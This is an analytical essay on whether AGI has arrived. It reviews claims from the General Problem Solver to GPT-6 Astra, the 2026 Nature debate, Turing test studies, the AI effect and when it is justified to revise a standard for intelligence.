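The *Nature* essay that Feser was answering is one of many public claims that AGI has already arrived. Typically, a machine does something few people expected, and someone calls it AGI, or nearly AGI, without defining the term precisely. Critics then apply a definition that the machine does not meet.

These announcements have become routine with language models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how companies introduce each new model with a table of benchmark scores, and people often take the rising scores as evidence that general intelligence is approaching.

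### From the General Problem Solver to o3

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action was not yet possible, the program set a new goal of removing the obstacle. It could use the same method to prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The name implied that a problem solver is general if its method does not depend on the subject. Simon and Newell announced in a 1957 lecture that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create".

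In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that researchers misled themselves by giving programs impressive names. He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a more accurate name for the General Problem Solver. The program's method was general, but people had to describe each problem in a form it could use, listing the possible actions and the differences each could reduce. Writing that description is a large part of the work of solving most real problems.

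DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient. He meant that researchers now knew how to build an AGI, not that Gato was one. His standard seems to have been the range of tasks one network could perform. But Gato learned mainly by imitating examples of those tasks, and it usually needed further training on demonstrations to learn a new one, so its range reflected the variety of its training data more than an ability to learn.

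In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they showed that it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They suggested that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. Unlike most people who make such claims, they gave a definition of intelligence, taken from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which included planning and learning from experience. They acknowledged that GPT-4 planned poorly and could not keep learning after its training, so it lacked part of intelligence by their own definition. Critics also reasonably objected that outsiders could not check which problems were new to GPT-4, because OpenAI did not disclose its training data.

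Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim that October in an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. The chatbots of the day could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and follow instructions for new tasks. The essay predicted that people would one day recognise them as the first AGIs despite their flaws, as we now recognise the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. This definition requires breadth but very little skill, which is why Morris and colleagues placed the claim at Level 1 on their scale. The comparison with ENIAC is also weak because a slow general-purpose computer can eventually finish any calculation that fits in its memory, while extra time often doesn't help a chatbot do a task it has failed.

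On the day OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it. Such a conversation mostly tests how well a model answers questions in text, which is what language models do best, and would not reveal that the model retains nothing afterwards.

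Two replies to the claims about o3 used Chollet's definition. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 87.5 per cent on Chollet's first set of puzzles, but he said he did not think o3 was AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argued in a 2025 paper that a system can solve such puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. Most real problems don't allow this, because people can't test every solution in advance.

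### The essay in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a careful argument in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already exists. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and they start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

Chen and colleagues then reject requirements they consider unfair. According to Erika Johnson, who described their essay for the University of California, they hold that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. No individual person is perfect or masters everything, yet we regard people as generally intelligent.

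Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They think the best language models have reached the lower two tiers. For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

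Chen and colleagues mainly argue, as Turing did, that we should judge machines on the same evidence as people. They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on a philosophy news site, and the comments below it quote several of the essay's replies to objections:

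| Objection | Chen and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods confidently | People also have false memories and biases, and assert them confidently |
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio |
| Models don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question correctly, would be intelligent without setting any |
| Models need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year |
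| Models have no inner model of the world | Being able to predict what would happen in different circumstances is enough |

The chess example works only if intelligence means skill. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, so by his definition the master who learned in a year is more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge. Chen and colleagues can define intelligence as skill, but they need to argue for that definition over Chollet's.

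The philosopher Daniel Story found a similar problem in the reply about bodies. The essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then describes counting human tasks that need a body as biased. Story wrote that an alien on the radio might be intelligent even if it lacked many human abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the essay for switching between "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because many people use AGI for a much more demanding standard, such as doing most paid work.

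#### Whether machines need more evidence than people

Chen and colleagues are right that we accept weak evidence of intelligence in people. But as with IQ tests, this is reasonable only because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which may not be true of machines.

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that knowing engineers built a system to produce human-like text should change what we infer from the text. He can normally tell that something in a shop is a piece of fruit by glancing at it, but a glance would no longer be enough if he knew that many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit.

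Maudlin's argument justifies more testing, but he does not think any amount of testing would be enough to prove intelligence. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. But the table is a poor comparison for language models, because they answer many questions whose answers nobody has stored in them.

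The pharmacologist Vannacci makes a related objection in the *Nature* piece *AI and the human mind* (2026), arguing that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour, so we have no reason to infer understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require cognitive behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. No machine seems able to meet this standard, since whatever a machine does results from some mechanism. Like Feser's argument, this reasoning could also count against human understanding once neuroscientists had explained the brain. Researchers also know much less about these models than Vannacci assumes. They know how training works but, as Bergen told Johnson, lack a detailed account of how it produced the models' abilities.

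#### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

The best-known reply also appeared in *Nature*, as a short letter. A longer version by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues redefined AGI and mistook success on benchmarks for general intelligence.

According to one history of the term, AGI originally meant flexible and robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and later definitions weakened this by accepting good benchmark scores or economically useful work instead. The original meaning it describes fits Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence and much of Goertzel's work. But it leaves out Gubrud, who in 1997 defined AGI partly by what it could do in industrial and military operations. An economic standard is therefore as old as the term, so appealing to the original meaning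 can't settle the dispute.

Their case against benchmarks is stronger. A benchmark tests a narrow skill without most of the context in which people use it, and training on similar examples can inflate the scores. The researchers cite work on medical models that kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, but became unstable when testers changed the questions slightly. These models had probably learned the pattern of the questions.

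Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons could then do the same with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. But the pigeons had only one skill, so it was easy to find tasks they could not do. Language models can do thousands of different things. That does not prove that they understand, but it makes the comparison with pigeons much less convincing.

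The best evidence for this objection comes from a 2025 study that asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, whereas the models tended to answer confidently even when the question mentioned the uncertainty. This undermines the essay's comparison between human and machine errors. People also make things up, but they can often say when they are unsure, which makes their mistakes easier to manage. Because this evidence is about behaviour, a future model could overcome the objection by expressing doubt at the right times.

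The reply's economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to show that AI could reliably do only a small share of the tasks in typical jobs, but those studies are little evidence about models released in 2026. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That figure depends on AI's cost and how quickly companies adopt it, as well as on what it can do.

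Neither side can refute the other with a test result, because they define general intelligence differently. Chen and colleagues have a good case if it means showing broad competence by the standards we apply to individual people. If it means being dependable in unfamiliar situations, they have not shown that current models qualify, and the news study suggests that at least some do not.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

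On 23 March 2026, the interviewer Lex Fridman released a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Fridman proposed what he called a perhaps "ridiculous" definition of AGI, a system that could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI."

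Huang's explanation made the standard much easier to meet. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but had not said the company must last. Huang said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people each paid 50 cents to use, and the company might go out of business soon after. He added that many websites of the early internet boom were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce.

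He was describing a possibility and did not name an AI that had done it. Three billion customers paying 50 cents each would bring in 1.5 billion dollars in revenue, but a company about to collapse might not be worth a billion. He also said he could not have predicted which of those early websites would succeed. Luck could therefore produce such a company. If 100,000 agents each launched an app with a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, even if none of them knew anything about business.

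Huang conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". Fridman had begun by asking for a system that could do Huang's job, and by that standard, Huang's answer implies that AGI has not been achieved. Fortune (2026) called the company-building criterion "a very unusual metric".

Elsewhere in the interview, Huang predicted that Nvidia would employ more software engineers, because their purpose is to solve problems and writing code is only one of their tasks. He compared them to radiologists, whose numbers grew even after computers became superhuman at reading scans. If he is right, the AGI he said we had achieved was not close to meeting the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming people at most paid work.

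Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks why people still refuse to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost 62,000 dollars in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without enough thought. One failure is weak evidence about whether AI can run a business, since many shops with human managers lose money too, but it illustrates the kind of judgement that running a business requires and launching a popular app might not.

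### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He added that people might look back and decide that AGI had arrived around then, perhaps with this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

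When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term AGI was no longer connected to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report by The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

He was even less definite about timing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He praised Turing for replacing the undefined idea of intelligence with an operational test, but offered no such test for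 AGI.

#### The result and the implied definition

Brockman stressed computer use more than any other advance, Fortune (2026) reported. Earlier AI agents could work with a program only if someone had written a special connector for it. Astra can look at the screen and operate ordinary software, so it can fill in forms, organise calendars and even lay out circuit boards. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had wanted this since 2015, because a system that could use a screen, keyboard and mouse could do any task people do on a computer.

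In April he had predicted an uneven AGI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, which suggests the definition he had in mind. His September claim was consistent with that prediction, but the test results fit it less well. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 per cent for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A system that fails more than a quarter of such a test is very useful but doesn't seem able to do almost any task.

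There is better evidence that Astra can combine skills. Huxiu describes how Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, had it build a virtual Library of Alexandria as it might have looked around 250 BC. Visitors could walk around, read the scrolls and compare several theories of how the library declined. The project required programming, historical research, design and storytelling. Huxiu argues that earlier models could do each of these separately but could not combine them into a finished product.

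Astra also seems better at knowing when to ask for help. OpenAI told two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older one worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to join. Under a definition that includes metacognition, this improvement is more relevant than a higher score in mathematics, though OpenAI chose the example.

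The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman thought it was a detail whether a system stores memories inside the model or in a "scratchpad", as long as it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. Burnell and colleagues would also accept written notes as memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not. Notes also have a practical limit. Huxiu points out that Astra discarded the shorthand it invented for one ARC-AGI-3 game and did not build on it in later tasks.

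#### Replies to the claims about Astra

Since Brockman gave no definition, journalists supplied their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had once required a system to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, although OpenAI's Charter says "most". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) described AGI as equal to human intelligence. Readers of these three reports could reasonably reach different conclusions about what Brockman had claimed.

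Four days after the launch, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He had already said in March that we had achieved it. The AGI Society complained that neither he nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed earlier.

The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The announcement made OpenAI's research look closer to AGI, but the proof could not show that Astra was AGI.

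Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if researchers could not find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra can't. The prediction is useful because anyone can check it, but Walsh gave no example. His standard is stricter than most, since even Morris and colleagues require competence at most cognitive tasks, not all of them.

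Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans an AGI must be smarter than, at what and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her questions are good, but they give us equal reason to doubt a confident denial. Without a stable definition, we can say at most that the claim that Astra is AGI is too vague to assess.

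Huxiu gives a less convincing reason for doubt, arguing that people would stop disagreeing if AGI had really arrived. But people who use different definitions could go on disagreeing whatever machines do.

OpenAI's leaders disagreed among themselves as well. The table sets their statements beside Huang's.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Claim | Standard given or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Jensen Huang | AGI achieved | an AI could start a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one |
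| April | Greg Brockman | 70 to 80 per cent there | almost any intellectual task done on a computer |
| late August | Sam Altman | not quite there, but an internal system by the end of the year | whatever he would be willing to call AGI |
| late August | Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief | 80 per cent of the way | none reported |
| 3 September | Greg Brockman | "I do think we're there" | no formal standard, but he stressed computer use |
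| 7 September | Jensen Huang | "AGI has arrived" | none |

Altman has also dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", in a podcast interview that Information Age quotes.

### Money, publicity and fluent language

Many critics explain these claims by commercial interest. According to R&D World, Marcus calls the expectation that AGI is close a "trillion dollar bet". Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that the weaker definitions of AGI often spread as commercial incentives grew.

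Nvidia and OpenAI have a commercial interest in claims of AGI, since any announcement that makes AI look more valuable may help both companies. Nvidia makes the chips that companies use to build large AI systems, and Brockman calls it OpenAI's preferred partner for computing power. Brockman also has a professional stake in whether Astra counts as AGI, because that would make OpenAI's decision to give up video generation and concentrate on text models look wise. He told Kantrowitz in the spring, after that decision, that text models were "going to go to AGI".

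None of this shows that money caused the claims, and some facts fit that explanation poorly. Altman had much the same commercial interest as Brockman but said only days earlier that OpenAI was not quite there. For several years, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations to Microsoft, yet the company never did so. Brockman spoke of the AGI era only after the contract had stopped depending on such a declaration. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a legal fight, but if it had simply wanted to profit from the label, it would probably have claimed AGI earlier. Huxiu describes the same sequence of events and declines to infer a motive from it.

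Academics with no product to sell, including Cowen and the four researchers in *Nature*, have made similar claims. Chen and colleagues argue that commercial pressure distorts the debate in the opposite direction, because industry leaders who care about profit demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an intelligent person.

More direct evidence shows that publicity affects how advances look. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had edited the footage of one of its Astra demonstrations, and Huxiu found a 15-second clip of a task that had taken 2 minutes 54 seconds. Nearly all the favourable examples in Huxiu's article came from people with early access or a partnership with OpenAI. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of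 problems replied that the model had only found solutions that others had already published, and OpenAI deleted the post. When the company announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it published 249 pages of manuscripts along with proofs that a computer could check.

Fluent language may also lead people to overestimate machines. Marcus says language models exploit the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a program with human-like abilities. It is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. The GPT-4.5 experiment shows how easily a machine can sound human, since judges picked it as the human over the real person in most conversations. But the judges were not asked whether the model was generally intelligent. The effect might help explain a verdict like Cowen's, which he reached by asking questions,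 but it is a weaker explanation for Brockman's claim, which he based mainly on what Astra could do with software.

A simpler explanation is that these systems are much broader than earlier ones. A single model can now write programs, work through mathematical problems, operate office software and learn unfamiliar games. The programs Goertzel knew in the 1990s could each do only one thing, and by that standard such a model would have looked remarkably general. People who use AGI in this older sense can sincerely believe that it has arrived, whether or not they have a financial stake in AI.

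Sceptics have reputations to protect too. Marcus has criticised the field's promises for more than two decades, and he says that a 2022 paper doubting that larger models would solve AI's core problems practically got him excommunicated from the field. *Why machines will still not rule the world* defends its authors' earlier book, which argued that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kinds of systems AGI would require. Admitting that AGI had arrived would embarrass any of these sceptics. Their motives are no more evidence against their arguments than Nvidia's profits are evidence against Huang's claim. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people, and it did disappoint many users.

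## Why standards change once machines meet them

People who say AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for intelligence because a machine has met the old one. The accusation is older than the term AGI. It is based on what researchers call the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it.

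### The AI effect

The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea into one sentence around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", the version most people know. Tesler says on his web page *CV* that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was referring to people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do never required intelligence.

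The misquotation turns a remark about intelligence into one about the name of a research field, and other well-known versions of the AI effect also concern the name. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which each successful program soon became part of the field that used it, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. John McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", a remark that Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) dates to the 1970s. But a bank can call its fraud detector ordinary software without changing its view of what intelligence is. During the AI winters, researchers sometimes avoided the term because it had a bad reputation. Companies now label almost anything "AI", so this version of the effect has largely reversed.

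In 2002, Rodney Brooks offered another explanation, observing that people dismiss a system as mere computation once they understand how it works. If he is right, part of what people mean by intelligence is that they can't see how the system works. But many critics already dismiss language models as statistics, even though researchers still cannot explain in detail how they work.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was a reasonable inference at the time. A chess game has too many possible continuations for any computer to examine them all, and the computers of the 1950s could examine very few. To play well, a program would apparently have to pick out the few moves worth considering,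 as people do.

In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. In a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that any program that good would be one "of general intelligence", and that it might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that grandmasters had helped to tune. Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* compares this approach to guessing a neighbour's four-digit passcode by trying every number from 0000 upwards, whereas a person might start with the neighbour's birth year. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or play any other game. It showed that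 a machine could play chess at the highest level without general intelligence, contrary to Hofstadter's guess.

Scientific American describes chess as having "suddenly" become less important to discussions of intelligence after the Deep Blue match, but specialists had doubted its importance for years. In *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, Marsland and Wilkins (1991) urged AI researchers to evaluate what chess still meant for their field now that computers had reached grandmaster level. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote game-playing programs, regretted that most work on computer chess was "engineering, not science" and expected the usual methods to yield little more of interest to AI (quoted in Chessprogramming wiki, *Artificial Intelligence*). His example was designing special chips to make programs faster, which is how IBM later built Deep Blue.

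Hofstadter was unimpressed by the result. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He objects that it reveals nothing about how people play or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He had once expected such a program to be generally intelligent. The match refuted that prediction, so it was more reasonable to revise his view of what chess requires than to conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, even though the revision looks like moving the goalposts. He had also wanted AI to explain human thought from the beginning of his career, and distanced himself from the field early on because it had other aims.

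### The Turing test

Turing based his test on a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge has to work out which of two hidden players is the woman. He replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He also made a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, the numbers in that prediction were not a pass mark for the test, though many people think a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges in five minutes.

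The first strong results came from a simplified Turing test in which each judge talks to only one partner. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time after five minutes, compared with 67 per cent for real people.

The same researchers then ran the harder version, with both a human and a machine. They first released the results in 2025, then published them in a journal with an additional experiment as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed 1,023 games.

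Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, to check that judges could recognise a weak program. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent.

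| System | Undergraduates, per cent | Prolific, per cent | Overall, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa 3.1, playing a character | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa 3.1, short instruction | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Both models passed when they played the character. In the additional experiment, 205 new participants had to talk for a full 15 minutes, but the longer conversations did not help judges beat chance against either model. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA.

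An independent test in Finland had a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, because its training data contained much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. They also had the model write its own role instructions, so it would not depend on a researcher's skill. At the end of their games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they did so.

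The Finnish result is much less certain than the American one because it comes from only 36 judges. The margin of error is wide enough that Finnish judges in general might be right about two-thirds of the time. The study also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could identify a machine at all.

#### The muted response

Scientific American wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test "barely made the news". When the journal version of the study appeared, Rao (2026) covered it in *AI has passed the Turing test*, part of The Week's "Under the Radar" series, and Bradley (2026) called the test rather antiquated in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*.

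Others disputed that the models had passed. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the results, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one participant did not want to call it a pass until a machine succeeded under further conditions. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that recent studies used a very simple version of the test, on which people do not perform well. It adds that a perfect imitation should score 50 per cent and never more, so 73 per cent would be a sign that something was wrong.

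Jones and Bergen reply that some people seem more human in a chat than others, so a machine can beat most people. Judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen admit that the human players might have done as well if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

The quiet response to machines passing the Turing test is weak evidence that anyone changed their standards. The results arrived in stages over two years rather than on a single day. Many experts had also rejected the test long before, and John Searle and Ned Block had published objections by 1981.

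### Four things people call goalpost-moving

#### Protecting what makes people special

Tesler's explanation is that people change the standard to keep intelligence for themselves. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea after noticing how defensively people talked about AlphaGo's victories at Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. Ten were attributes AI already shared to some extent, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality and feeling love.

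People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the other group did. In a later experiment, merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. The researchers had also expected participants to rate logic and language as less essential, but they did not. This matters because the AI effect is supposed to work by downgrading whatever machines can do. The experiments also measured views about being human, not about being intelligent. Someone can think love is essential to being human without requiring an intelligent machine to feel it.

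In a smaller study, 133 people rated their own minds as more capable of acting and feeling after reading examples of what ChatGPT could do, according to pilyoung's summary in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. Both studies measured reactions within minutes. An article from SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, raises the question of whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop reacting this way.

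#### Learning that a test was a poor one

People also revise a standard when a machine's success shows that the test did not measure what they thought. Chess is the clearest example. *Summits and Goalposts*, by the philosophy blogger gus1365199, gives another. Researchers thought that knowing common-sense facts captured something essential about understanding, until language models got nearly everything right on CommonSenseQA, a test of such facts. The blogger calls these cases false summits, after the lower peaks that climbers mistake for the top. On this view, people had misjudged where the goal was and did not move it.

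#### Different people with different standards

Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who reviewed Hofstadter's book, recalls that the prediction about chess seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he says hindsight may have coloured his memory. If he remembers correctly, he did not need to change his mind when Deep Blue won. Someone who read Hofstadter in 1979 and heard Davis in 1997 might think that "AI researchers" had changed their standards, when the two researchers had disagreed all along.

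A group's standard for AGI can appear to rise even if none of its members changes their mind. Suppose 100 people each have a fixed idea of how capable an AGI must be, with two people at every level from 51 to 100 on some scale. When the best machine is at level 40, all 100 deny that it is an AGI, and the average level they require is 75.5. When machines reach level 75, half of the people are satisfied, and the 50 who still object require an average of 88. Anyone who listens only to the sceptics will think the standard has risen by 12.5 points.

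The same example shows why disputes grow as machines improve. Everybody agreed at level 40, but they are evenly split at level 75. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2026 that a vague target becomes more disputed as one gets nearer to it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument in an essay that gus1365199 quotes. Around 2006, "AGI" was a useful term for systems far more general than a spam filter, and nobody needed to know exactly where it began. Today's best systems are inside the "fuzzy conceptual cloud": they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

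#### Lowering the bar

Standards can also become easier to meet. In June 2014, the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. The organisers had turned Turing's 30 per cent prediction into a pass mark. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have met that standard overall in the American study even without a character to play, although judges usually identified them correctly. ELIZA would have missed it by only three percentage points among the Prolific participants.

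Critics make the same complaint about more recent claims, including the *Nature* essay that declared AGI already here. Lowering the bar can be justified, since the old one may have demanded something few people can do. But it deserves as much suspicion as raising it, particularly when whoever lowers it has a system that would then pass.

### When a change is justified

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to separate reasonable changes from unreasonable ones. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is generally intelligent and a 90 per cent chance that it is narrow. We also believe that 90 per cent of general systems would pass a certain test, but only 5 per cent of narrow ones. If the system passes, the probability that it is general becomes:

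(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 = 67 per cent

Now suppose we discover that half of narrow systems can pass:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.09 ÷ 0.54 = 17 per cent

The system, its result, and our idea of general intelligence are the same in both cases. We have only learned that the test is easier for narrow systems than we thought, so anyone who was impressed at first and then lost interest would be reasoning correctly.

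A test that was a good sign of general ability when somebody proposed it may be a poor one by the time a machine passes it. As Chollet warned, developers can build a narrow system specifically to pass a famous test. Few narrow programs could have played good chess in 1958, but by 1997 IBM could design chips for the purpose.

#### What makes a revision suspect

We need a reason to raise our estimate of a narrow system's chance of passing the test from 5 per cent to 50, and that reason can't assume that the machine is unintelligent. If a critic argues that the test must be easy for narrow systems because this machine passed and machines are not intelligent, the argument is circular. Someone who reasons this way will discount every pass. Independent evidence might come from studying how the machine passed, or from finding that it fails at related tasks.

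For Deep Blue we have both kinds of evidence. Its engineers knew how it chose moves, and it could do nothing but play chess.

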